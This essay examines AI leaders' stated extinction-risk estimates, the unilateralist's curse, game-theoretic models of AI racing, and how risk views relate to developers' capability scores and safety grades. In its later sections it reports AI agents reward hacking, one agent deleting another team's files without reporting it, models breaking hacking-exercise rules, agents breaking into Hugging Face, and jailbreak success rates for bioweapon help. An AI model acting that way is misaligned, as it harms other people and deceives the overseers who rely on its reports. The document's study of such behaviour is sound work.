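There is less evidence about what people say in private. Around the end of 2023, an employee at a leading AI company told a journalist that they had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone relevant and that the concern was usually genuine. But this is one anonymous person vouching for colleagues. Field and colleagues' interviews are better evidence, because the interviewees were promised anonymity and had no employer to promote. Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations.

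As Nolan noted, Anthropic and OpenAI will also have to describe the risks of their business, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectuses they publish before selling shares. The law punishes companies that mislead investors, so a prospectus deserves more trust than a social media post. But lawyers list remote dangers as a precaution, so a mention of extinction would not show how likely the company thinks extinction is.

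### Reasons to sound calm

People who sell AI have at least as much reason to play the danger down as to exaggerate it. Playing it down reassures customers, gives regulators less cause to act, and makes it easier to hire engineers who would rather not think that they are endangering their families. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks everyone on its list who leads or co-founded a frontier developer, and describes the mark as "an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty". That description seems fair, because someone who has spent ten years on a product may sincerely find it hard to believe that it is dangerous.

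Academics face pressure too. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI without human help, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a frontier company thought academics were afraid of losing funding. Sceptical interviewees said, however, that frontier companies exaggerate what their systems can do because they answer to investors. Such exaggeration would tend to raise estimates of p(doom), since more powerful systems are usually more dangerous.

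Because these biases can raise or lower an estimate, knowing who gave a figure is not enough to correct it. Statements made against the speaker's own interest are more informative. Coxon lost his shares, and Shengjia Zhao of Meta signed the July letter while his chief executive was complaining about talk of doom. Comparable evidence for a low estimate would be a safety researcher who decided that the danger was small and gave up a career over it. Amodei's warnings and Zuckerberg's optimism both suit their companies, so on their own they are weak evidence of what either man believes, although each has been consistent for years.

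### How much disagreement is left

Definitions can't explain most of the spread. The 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey all read the same question, and their answers ran from 0% to 100%, as Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, points out. Their mean was 16%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. (Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, but they learned from overlapping text, so their agreement tells us little about the risk.)

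A 2022 forecasting tournament asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. The top of that range is several hundred thousand times the bottom, although everyone was asked about the same outcome. By comparison, a change of wording in the AI Impacts surveys doubled the median.

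The companies can be ranked only roughly by how worried their leaders are. Amodei asks for rules that would bind Anthropic, and Zuckerberg kept Meta out of a coordinated slowdown. Their actions match their statements, so Anthropic's leadership is very probably more worried than Meta's. Musk's 20% estimate has no time frame, Google DeepMind's leaders will say only that the risk isn't zero, and Altman has given no firm figure, so nobody can rank their three companies.

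Much of the remaining range in estimates makes no difference to a decision. At the 10% break-even risk in the earlier example, people who say one in a million and people who say 1% will both go ahead. The number of people on each side of 10% does matter. Between 41% and 51% of the machine-learning researchers in 2023 put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the question. If five of them, picked at random, each ran a developer and acted on their own estimate, the chance that all five would hold back is between 1% and 4%.

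Even if worried people ran the developers, at least one would probably still go ahead. A quarter of the AI safety leaders put p(doom) at 14% or less. If five people chosen at random from that group each ran a developer, and the break-even risk were 14%, there would be a 76% chance of at least one going ahead. The true chance would probably be higher, because a single training run or release carries only part of the risk that p(doom) covers.

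## Three accounts of whose view sets the pace

Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%, and his company trains some of the most capable models in the world. The basic model of the unilateralist's curse doesn't explain this, because in that model a developer with a high enough estimate holds back. The curse is one of three accounts of how beliefs about risk affect the speed of development. Perhaps the most worried people instead build AI to keep less careful people out of the lead. Or perhaps no developer's estimate matters much, because competitors, investors and governments set the speed.

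### The least worried developer decides

The curse is worst when nobody can undo the step. When steps are reversible, Bostrom and colleagues expect a milder problem, in which people waste effort doing and undoing the same thing. One of their real examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments knew until the late 1970s. Each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the magazine The Progressive, who believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, pieced the mechanism together and published it, which left the four governments with much less to protect.

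AI developers can lose their reasons for restraint in the same way. Suppose a developer holds back a model because releasing it would do 10 units of harm and only 6 of good. A rival then releases a similar model, which gives attackers most of what they want and customers some of what they want. The first developer's release would now add perhaps 2 units of harm and 3 of good, so it releases too, without having changed its mind about the danger.

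One optimist can therefore decide for the whole industry, even if everyone else in it remains pessimistic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains the company's rules on catastrophic risk, gives this as a reason not to pause alone. If one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

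Many industries keep the unilateralist's curse under control. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher whose computer search turns up a possible malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages that exist to catch side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters where no later check would catch a mistake, as with small chances of extreme harm, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three categories. People also have little data on extreme risks, so they rely on theoretical models and reach very different estimates, which makes the curse stronger. AI has gained some later checks since he wrote, such as the outside evaluators Anthropic now allows to work inside the company, but a developer that adopts a check voluntarily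 can usually drop it.

### Would a careful optimist hold back?

One objection to the curse is that rational developers would allow for being the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational actors could do this even without talking to one another. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out the mathematics for juries in 1998. When a conviction has to be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, and a rational juror takes that into account.

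To apply this to AI, suppose that a step is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each of five developers privately judges which it is and is right 75% of the time. If each acts on its own judgement and the step is bad, at least one developer will take it 76% of the time. Now consider a developer that judges the step to be good. Its decision matters only if the other four hold back, which means that all four judged the step to be bad. With one judgement for the step and four against, the chance that the step is good is 1 in 28, so this developer should hold back as well.

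But if every developer reasoned like that, none would ever act, and a rival's restraint would be no evidence of its verdict. Each developer could then go back to trusting its own verdict. In the stable solution, each developer with a favourable verdict acts 43% of the time. At that rate, its rivals' restraint is just enough evidence against acting to offset its own favourable verdict.

| Rule | Bad step happens, five developers | Bad step happens, eleven developers | Good step happens, five developers |
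| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each follows its own verdict | 76% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Each allows for being the most optimistic | 43% | 43% | 86% |
| They hold a majority vote | 10% | 3% | 90% |

So the objection is right that the curse affects developers who take their own estimates at face value. If all developers allowed for the curse, adding more of them would hardly increase the danger, though a vote would still do much better.

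AI companies probably don't meet the conditions for this. The reasoning works only if a rival's restraint reflects its judgement of the risk, but an AI developer that hasn't taken a step may lack the computing power or be planning to take it next month. The developers also have to want the same outcome, and a company that would profit from going first has a reason to act despite its rivals' doubts. Finally, the developers need practice. Oil companies bidding for offshore leases in the United States have come close to following the theory, but they bid repeatedly and find out afterwards how much oil they bought, whereas nobody could learn from an extinction in that way.

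### When acting alone does good

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record favours people who act without permission. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It opposes adding another general reason to defer, because conformity, loyalty and punishment already discourage such people. It also claims that in fields that need special caution, such as weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and well-meaning individuals acting alone are a minor factor.

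Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that even if the curse helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, it could still be worth curing now. A better reply is that hardly anyone on the essay's list risked a global disaster. If Semmelweis had been wrong, for example, some doctors would have wasted time washing their hands. The exception is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm in 1983, and he is famous for holding back.

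Readers of the essay also objected that the curse assumes everyone is pursuing the common good. The Church and Galileo disagreed about values as well as astronomy, and many officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. The same doubt applies to AI companies, since a company acting for profit can appear to be acting on optimism about the risk.

According to a comment on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, a 2025 essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work), people reach different conclusions only because they honestly disagree about how much economic growth matters and how steeply the risk rises with capability. The comment calls this "a dispute over facts and forecasts, not a coordination failure". If that were the full explanation, developers that chose to build would have no reason to want a rule slowing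 everyone down. Yet Amodei and Pachocki have both asked for one. Someone who won't stop alone but asks for a rule that binds everybody is probably responding to rivals as well as to their own estimate of the risk. Some of the industry's requests may be for show, though. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

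### The most worried developers go first

Amodei justifies Anthropic by comparing the overall risk with what it would be "if we didn’t exist". Suppose a developer expects a 25% chance of catastrophe if its rivals lead, and 22% if it takes part, because it would be more careful than they are. By this reasoning, it would take part even though both figures are high.

The earlier break-even rule doesn't apply to this choice. If success is worth 1 and catastrophe costs k, a world with risk p has an expected value of 1 − (1 + k)p. Taking part therefore gains (1 + k) times the risk without the developer minus the risk with it. A larger k makes the gain or loss bigger, but can't turn one into the other. The level of p(doom) drops out, and only the difference decides:

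| Risk if it stays out | Risk if it takes part | Decision with a 10% break-even rule | Decision by comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 1% | builds | builds |
| 25% | 22% | holds back | builds |
| 95% | 92% | holds back | builds |
| 4% | 5% | builds | stays out |

People's estimates of the risk still limit how much they can hope to reduce it. Someone who puts it at 0.1% can't hope to reduce it by more than 0.1 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 25% might hope to reduce it by much more. Founding a company to make AI safer therefore appeals most to people who fear AI most, and people who are less worried need another motive, such as profit.

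*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a bleaker result with a model of two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Let V be the value of the technology, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and D the damage from a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. Letting the other player go first is worth −(1 − π)D, because a catastrophe would hit both players. D cancels out of the comparison, so going first is better whenever πV is greater than I.

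If π is 80% and I is 10, for example, each player wants to go first once V exceeds 12.5, whether D is 100 or a million. But when D is 100, deploying has a negative expected value until V reaches 37.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, both players race to deploy even though they know the expected value is negative. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

A player who also thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", which equals D times the difference between the two safety probabilities. If a player puts its own safety probability at 80% and its rival's at 77%, a D of 100 lowers the minimum value at which it deploys from 12.5 to 8.75. With a D of 1,000, it would deploy even if the technology were worth nothing, to stop its rival from deploying first. So the players who most fear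 a catastrophe, and are surest that they are safer than their rivals, race hardest. Tan calls this the unilateralist's curse, but this is a loose use of the term, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step is equally harmful whoever takes it.

Tan's model depends on the rival going ahead if the player waits. Safety improves with research time, so both players would face less danger if both waited, but neither can make the other wait. Tan mentions an earlier model in which shared danger restrains two players, but says that model describes a choice they make before the race begins.

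### Rivals who can see each other stop

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two firms that care only about profit. Each firm sees the other's progress and can respond at any moment by speeding up, slowing down or pausing. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the better of their AI models is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible, and the risk can grow as the gap widens.

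Both firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, the only stable outcome of this kind is pacing, in which both stay level with safety research. At risks in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year at full speed and by 10% a year at the pace of safety research. Both are then better off pacing if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 10% a year, but they may still race if each expects the other to.

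A firm that pauses can expect its rival to pause too, so the level of risk matters again. Secrecy weakens the incentive to pause, because if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, one that keeps going builds a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that restraint depends heavily on openness about what firms have built internally.

Both firms in the model know the true risk, however. If one of them believed the risk was low, it would presumably race, and the other would face the choice that Tan describes. Honest disagreement about p(doom) could then end restraint that two equally worried firms would have kept up, and the least worried developer would again set the pace.

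### How the comparison can go wrong

Rivals can also respond to a new developer by speeding up, which the calculation that turned 25% into 22% leaves out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* makes a similar point about countries, with nuclear weapons and the space race as its clearest examples. Amodei admits that companies can provoke one another too.

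Imagine that the risk would be 20% without any of five would-be developers. Each expects to lower it by three percentage points. In fact each raises it by one, because its extra care doesn't make up for the faster race:

| | Risk after all five enter |
| --- | --- |
| If each had been right about its own effect | 5% |
| What actually happens | 25% |

None of the five developers can discover that it was wrong to join, because none can observe what would have happened if it had stayed out. The later ones may even feel more confident that they should join. The fifth sees a 24% risk and rivals it doesn't trust, and both seem like good reasons to join.

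Someone who takes a danger seriously can still misjudge what others will do, as Joseph Rotblat came to believe he had. Bostrom and colleagues tell his story for a different purpose. In 1939 the Polish physicist realized that splitting uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

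### Selection by confidence in one's own influence

The curse may therefore still apply, but it would select developers who overestimate how much good they do by taking part, rather than those who underestimate how dangerous AI is, as it ordinarily does.

Suppose ten groups are thinking of starting an AI company, and each new company would actually add one percentage point to the risk. Each group estimates its own effect with a random error whose standard deviation is three points, and goes ahead if it expects to lower the risk. Each group has a 37% chance of going ahead, so on average nearly four of the ten do. Those groups expect to lower the risk by about two points each, on average, but together they raise it by nearly four. The calculation doesn't use anyone's p(doom), so the founders could be the most pessimistic people in the field about AI and still be the most optimistic about their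 own effect on the risk.

The harm also grows with the number of companies that wrongly expect to help, because each one adds another point of risk. With the hydrogen bomb, one magazine was enough to publish the design, and a second publication would have added little. Among AI companies, the number that are overconfident matters as well as how overconfident the worst one is. A stricter standard would help, much as it does in the original curse. If each company went ahead only when it expected to lower the risk by at least three points, fewer than one in ten would do so.

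A worried company would make the same decision to build, for the same stated reason, whether or not its presence lowers the risk. The decision therefore doesn't show whether the company is right about its influence. Better evidence would be whether its rivals became more careful or merely faster after it arrived.

### Competition, capital and government set the speed

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money". He blames the present danger on a few companies racing for market share and investors' cash with little to restrain them. The strongest form of this account implies that if Amodei and Zuckerberg swapped jobs, the two companies would talk about AI differently, but the next big advance would arrive at about the same time.

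The need for funding can produce that result by limiting who stays at the frontier. Training the best models costs far more than most companies earn from them at first, so developers have to keep persuading investors to fund them. A developer that falls several months behind has to cut its prices, which leaves less money for the next model. Leaders who would accept this for the sake of safety tend not to stay at the frontier. Those who remain may hold very different views about extinction, but all of them have been willing to keep pace with competitors.

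Competition can also reduce safety even if no one thinks disaster is unlikely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes a model that Armstrong and two colleagues published in 2016, in which several firms each decide how much safety to give up for speed. Cutting safety makes a firm more likely to win the race, which gives its competitors a reason to cut safety too. Outside investors have a large stake in that race. Axios estimated in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

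Governments also add pressure. "We can't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, according to Axios. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Politicians in both US parties have worried about falling behind. A Lawfare article that criticizes the idea of an AI race quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by out-innovating it, and the Democrat Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere.

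In these conditions, one developer's restraint achieves little. If the leading company is three months ahead of the next one and stops for good, the frontier stands still for three months and then advances at its old speed, or somewhat more slowly if rivals had been learning from the leader's discoveries. A company further back could stop without noticeably changing the pace. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic thinks a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to take part.

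Some people go further and say that nobody could stop AI. Obsolete's *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable* describes effective accelerationism, a movement that treats human-level AI as inevitable and calls the force driving it "technocapital". Karpf believes that money drives the race but rejects that conclusion, because laws can change what is profitable. Tan's model suggests how much this could matter, even if nobody's p(doom) changed. If the player who came second received 40% of the prize instead of nothing, the technology would have to be worth five times as much before anyone wanted to go first. If the two shared the prize equally, going first would bring no advantage.

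This account explains the industry's overall speed better than it explains the differences between companies. Developers under similar pressure choose different safeguards, perhaps because their leaders hold different beliefs about risk. Governments and investors have such beliefs too. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", which ranks losing the race above every other danger, including loss of control. The risk estimate that sets the pace may therefore be a government official's rather than a developer's.

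### What each account predicts

More than one account could be true, since the least worried company might weaken everyone's safeguards while investors set the pace. Some evidence also fits more than one account. A worried company in the lead would count against the idea that the least worried set the pace, but that company could be ahead because of its fears or because it raised the most money. If a developer loosens a rule after a rival moves, any of the three accounts could explain it, so the timing and the developer's stated reason matter more than the change itself.

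| Test | The least worried decide | The most worried go first | Money and government decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is ahead, and who is careful? | Companies with low estimates lead and have the weakest safeguards | Worried companies are at or near the front, with stronger safeguards than their rivals | Computing power, revenue and talent predict who leads; estimates don't |
| Do less careful rivals loosen the others' rules? | Yes, soon after a rival acts, and the others cite it | Yes, when a rule would cost a worried company its place at the front | Rules loosen when they cost sales or investment, or when officials want speed |
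| Can worried developers slow the others? | Only if the least worried developer agrees | Yes, if rivals can see restraint and match it; otherwise they won't slow down alone | Only by changing the law or what customers and investors reward |

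## Do risk estimates predict who is ahead or who is careful?

Anthropic had the strongest AI model on sale in November 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%. Meta, whose chief executive complains about talk of doom, was well behind. Among the other developers, the link between leaders' views of risk and their companies' records is less clear, especially on safety.

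The capability scores below date from late October and November and come from Artificial Analysis, which tests other companies' models. The Future of Life Institute published its safety grades in July, and Gray Swan, a security start-up, published its cheating rates in December. A dash means the figure is missing or not comparable.

| Company | Leader's stated risk | Capability score | Safety grade | Cheating rate | Are its best model's weights public? |
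| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Amodei: 25% | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | C+, 1st of 9 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | no |
| OpenAI | Altman: no firm figure | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | C, 2nd | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | no |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: "non-zero" | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | C, 3rd | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | no |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: no figure | 44 (Muse Wonder) | 4th | – | no, only weaker models |
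| xAI | Musk: usually 20% | – | F, 7th | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | no |
| Z.ai | Zhang: no figure | 32 (GLM-5.3) | 5th or 6th | high, but below xAI's | yes |
| DeepSeek | Liang: none known | 32 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | F, 8th | – | yes |
| Moonshot AI | none known | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | not assessed | high, but below xAI's | not yet in late October |

### Who is ahead

Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October. The index now combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In one coding test, AI agents attempt 132 tasks in real open-source projects, and the score depends on whether the people who maintain each project would accept the change. The questions or answers are private for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train a model specifically to score well.

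Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first of 74 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on its predecessor, putting it at 62 and ahead of Google's best model, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If the unilateralist's curse explained pace, Meta should have been at the top of this ranking and Anthropic near the bottom.

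xAI has probably been close to the front as well. On September 1, using an older version of the index, Artificial Analysis found that its Grok 4.6 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 61, five points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is small. Effort settings change a model's score by far more than that. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much. Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its highest setting, at about $27 and 44 minutes per task. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on another benchmark, which has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and finance. So the leader is either Anthropic or OpenAI, depending on the test.

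Meta, the least worried large American developer, was clearly behind in November, but its position has changed a lot within the year. In April its Muse Spark was behind only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among the laboratories, ahead of both xAI and Google. Google then released Gemini 4, and the new index in October used harder tests. Meta also has a stronger model than the one that scored 44, Muse Wonder Full, which beat every other model on a test of reading long professional documents.

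Leads in AI are now short. GPT-4 topped the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led it for much more than three months. Amodei and Zuckerberg have each held their views on risk for years. Such steady views can't explain who is first in a particular month, though they might help explain which companies stay near the front for years.

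The Chinese developers and the models with published weights are further behind. In late October, the best models with downloadable weights, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, were 26 points behind the leader. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, was 12 points behind. In the previous version of the index, the gap for open models was only 3 points, so much of the lag depends on which tests Artificial Analysis uses. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in hacking and other cyber tasks, the best open-weight model performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

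Publishing weights that far behind the leaders affects practice more than pace. In China, the leaders' estimates are mostly unknown, so we can't test whether low worry explains the choice to publish. In the United States, the least worried leader has moved toward secrecy. Muse Spark was Meta's first model without open weights. Meta has since published a small model, Muse Glimmer, but kept its best one closed.

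These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. A developer that held back its strongest model out of caution would look weaker than it is, so the rankings probably understate how far ahead the cautious companies are. Safeguards can also lower a model's score. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, Anthropic's standard safety system passed flagged requests to weaker models, which wrote about 4% of the output. Fable 5.2 ranked first with a similar system on.

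### Who is careful

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, present harms, written safety rules, preparation for existential danger, governance, and openness with information. Each expert gave grades from A (4 points) to F (0 points) in each area, and the institute averaged them.

Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index and led in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI did better because it tests for more dangers and works with more outside testers. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). These three were closer to one another than to xAI, which scored 0.65, or DeepSeek, which scored 0.47, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic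 tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports. No company scored above C− on existential danger.

The apparent link between worry and care at Anthropic is partly built into the measure, because the experts also graded how seriously companies talk about extreme risks. They faulted Mistral, the French developer that came last, partly because its leaders play those risks down. A leader can therefore raise the company's grade a little just by warning about catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI risk, although it left the grading to the panel.

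Leaders' warnings about AI aren't enough to earn a company a good grade, as xAI's result shows. Despite Musk's warnings, the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure that connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Z.ai, whose chief executive signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, has no published safety framework, and the experts attributed its grade largely to Chinese regulation. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth under a chief executive who has little patience for such warnings, helped by fuller written rules and by paying people who report flaws that could lead to catastrophe.

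The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's second place might have been harder to defend a few months later.

Gray Swan tested how the models behave, not how the companies are run. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Researchers call this reward hacking, because a model trained with rewards can learn to get the reward without doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

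This kind of cheating has little to do with extinction directly, but *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the argument that the same habit could do far more damage where more is at stake. Some experimental evidence supports this. In August, Anthropic's researchers found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

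The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI's best model cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's in 4.1%, so Anthropic, the company with the highest stated risk, was not the most careful by this measure. Google's results are even harder to explain by what its leaders believe. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, which is more than Musk's Grok 4.7. Since these three models came from the same company, much of the variation must come from how developers train each model.

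Anthropic did better than OpenAI on a different test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted how often models broke the rules in hacking exercises, for instance by attacking systems that weren't part of the exercise. In July, 茄子 (2026) reported in *最新安全评估报告* that three OpenAI models tried this in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%. UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some cases. The models were older than those in Gray Swan's December results, and the tasks were different, so both findings could be right, and neither company's models reliably cheat less than the other's.

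Customers also dislike agents that fake their work, so a low cheating rate may reflect a wish to sell a better product as much as fear of catastrophe. Tests of weapons safeguards are closer to the danger people worry about. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to trick GPT-6.2 Astra into helping with a biological weapon worked 2.9% of the time, compared with 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about a quarter of the time against Astra and nearly half the time against Neon. Both companies' leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and neither has given a firm risk estimate that could account for the difference.

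### Too few companies for a correlation

Only two of the leaders in the table, Amodei and Musk, have given a percentage. Two companies with different estimates and different safety scores always produce a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so we can infer almost nothing about developers in general from these two.

Ranking the leaders by how worried they sound brings in more companies, but the result depends on guesses. Among the leaders of the five large American developers, Amodei ranks first, Musk second because of his 20% estimate, and Zuckerberg last. Altman and Hassabis could go in either order. The rank correlation between this order and the order of the companies' safety grades is 0.3 or 0.4. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Shuffling the companies at random would give a match at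 least that good between 26% and 34% of the time.

The result depends almost entirely on Anthropic. Among the other four companies, the correlation is −0.2 or −0.4, so more worry goes with slightly less care. Someone who doubts that Musk's number reflects how he acts might rank him fourth for worry, which could raise the correlation across all five companies to as high as 0.9. Moving one man two or three places changes the correlation so much that there is good reason not to trust any of these results.

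The evidence on capability is a little better. Of the four American companies with a current score, the most worried ranks first and the least worried ranks last. Chance would produce that one time in twelve. But Meta was third in September, and xAI has no current score, so this pattern could disappear with the next few releases.

The five companies give less evidence than five independent cases would. OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, researchers move between all five companies, and each company copies the others' methods.

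The head of a leading company might also become worried because they see the strongest models months before the public does. In that case, the company's high risk estimate would be a result of its lead and would not explain why it leads.

### The founding record

Several founders were worried about AI before they had a lead, which partly answers the question. OpenAI began in December 2015, ten months after Altman's warning about superhuman machine intelligence. Musk, another of its founders, has often said that he wanted a counterweight to Google because its co-founder Larry Page wasn't taking the danger seriously. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, saying that they would put safety first. Musk started xAI in 2023 after accusing the existing laboratories of training their models to be untruthful, which he considered dangerous. DeepMind arguably belongs in this group too, since one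 of its founders, Shane Legg, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

People who thought the existing developers weren't careful enough have repeatedly responded by founding another one. Their fears can't have come only from seeing frontier models, though later models may have strengthened those fears. All three of the newer companies got close to the frontier. Two have the best safety grades in the industry and the third has a failing grade, so a founder's worry has predicted a company's ambition better than how careful it is.

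These cases are also all successes. Some worried people chose not to start a company, and others started companies that never reached the frontier. Neither group appears in a list of frontier developers, and without them nobody can say whether worry makes success more likely.

The record suggests that people worried about catastrophic risk have affected the pace of AI development. Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), he argued that OpenAI should make its language models bigger as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it could build a lead and then use it to work on safety. Some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. In January 2020 he, Jared Kaplan and other colleagues published the scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves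 with more data, computing power and size. Anyone could then see how much better a larger model was likely to be.

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers that June, and interest in large language models grew across the industry. Hao found that researchers at Google and Meta asked for the resources to compete, but their leaders held off until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. This delay makes it hard to argue that somebody else would have done the same thing at the same time, though Google had invented the underlying design and might have done it a few years later. The episode fits the account in which the most worried developers go first. It also suggests that the lead Amodei wanted to use for safety work drew in competitors, which left less time for that work.

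### Compute, algorithms, talent and money

Anthropic could be ahead for reasons unrelated to its leaders' fears, most obviously its computing power. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's bill for computing power, including infrastructure, at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, Anthropic's spending rises by a third each year relative to OpenAI's, which would help the younger company catch up.

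Compute explains much less about the order of the others. Meta is one of the largest owners of computing power and Anthropic rents most of what it uses, yet Meta was 21 points behind. Google designs its own AI chips, and Broadcom, which helps produce them, shipped the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter, some of it for Anthropic. Google was still third. A developer evidently needs an enormous amount of compute to stay near the front, but having more than its rivals doesn't put it first.

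Better algorithms may matter more than compute. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and he said that outsiders had usually guessed too high. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, because companies also use compute to run experiments and serve customers. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need many experiments to find better algorithms.

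Google DeepMind gave a different account of its progress. In October 2026 it credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually strong score to more compute and more investment in the organisation, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It found no significant speed-up from AI doing its research, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its account had changed by late November, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory now that Hassabis is its chair, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Outsiders can't inspect the work that either company is describing.

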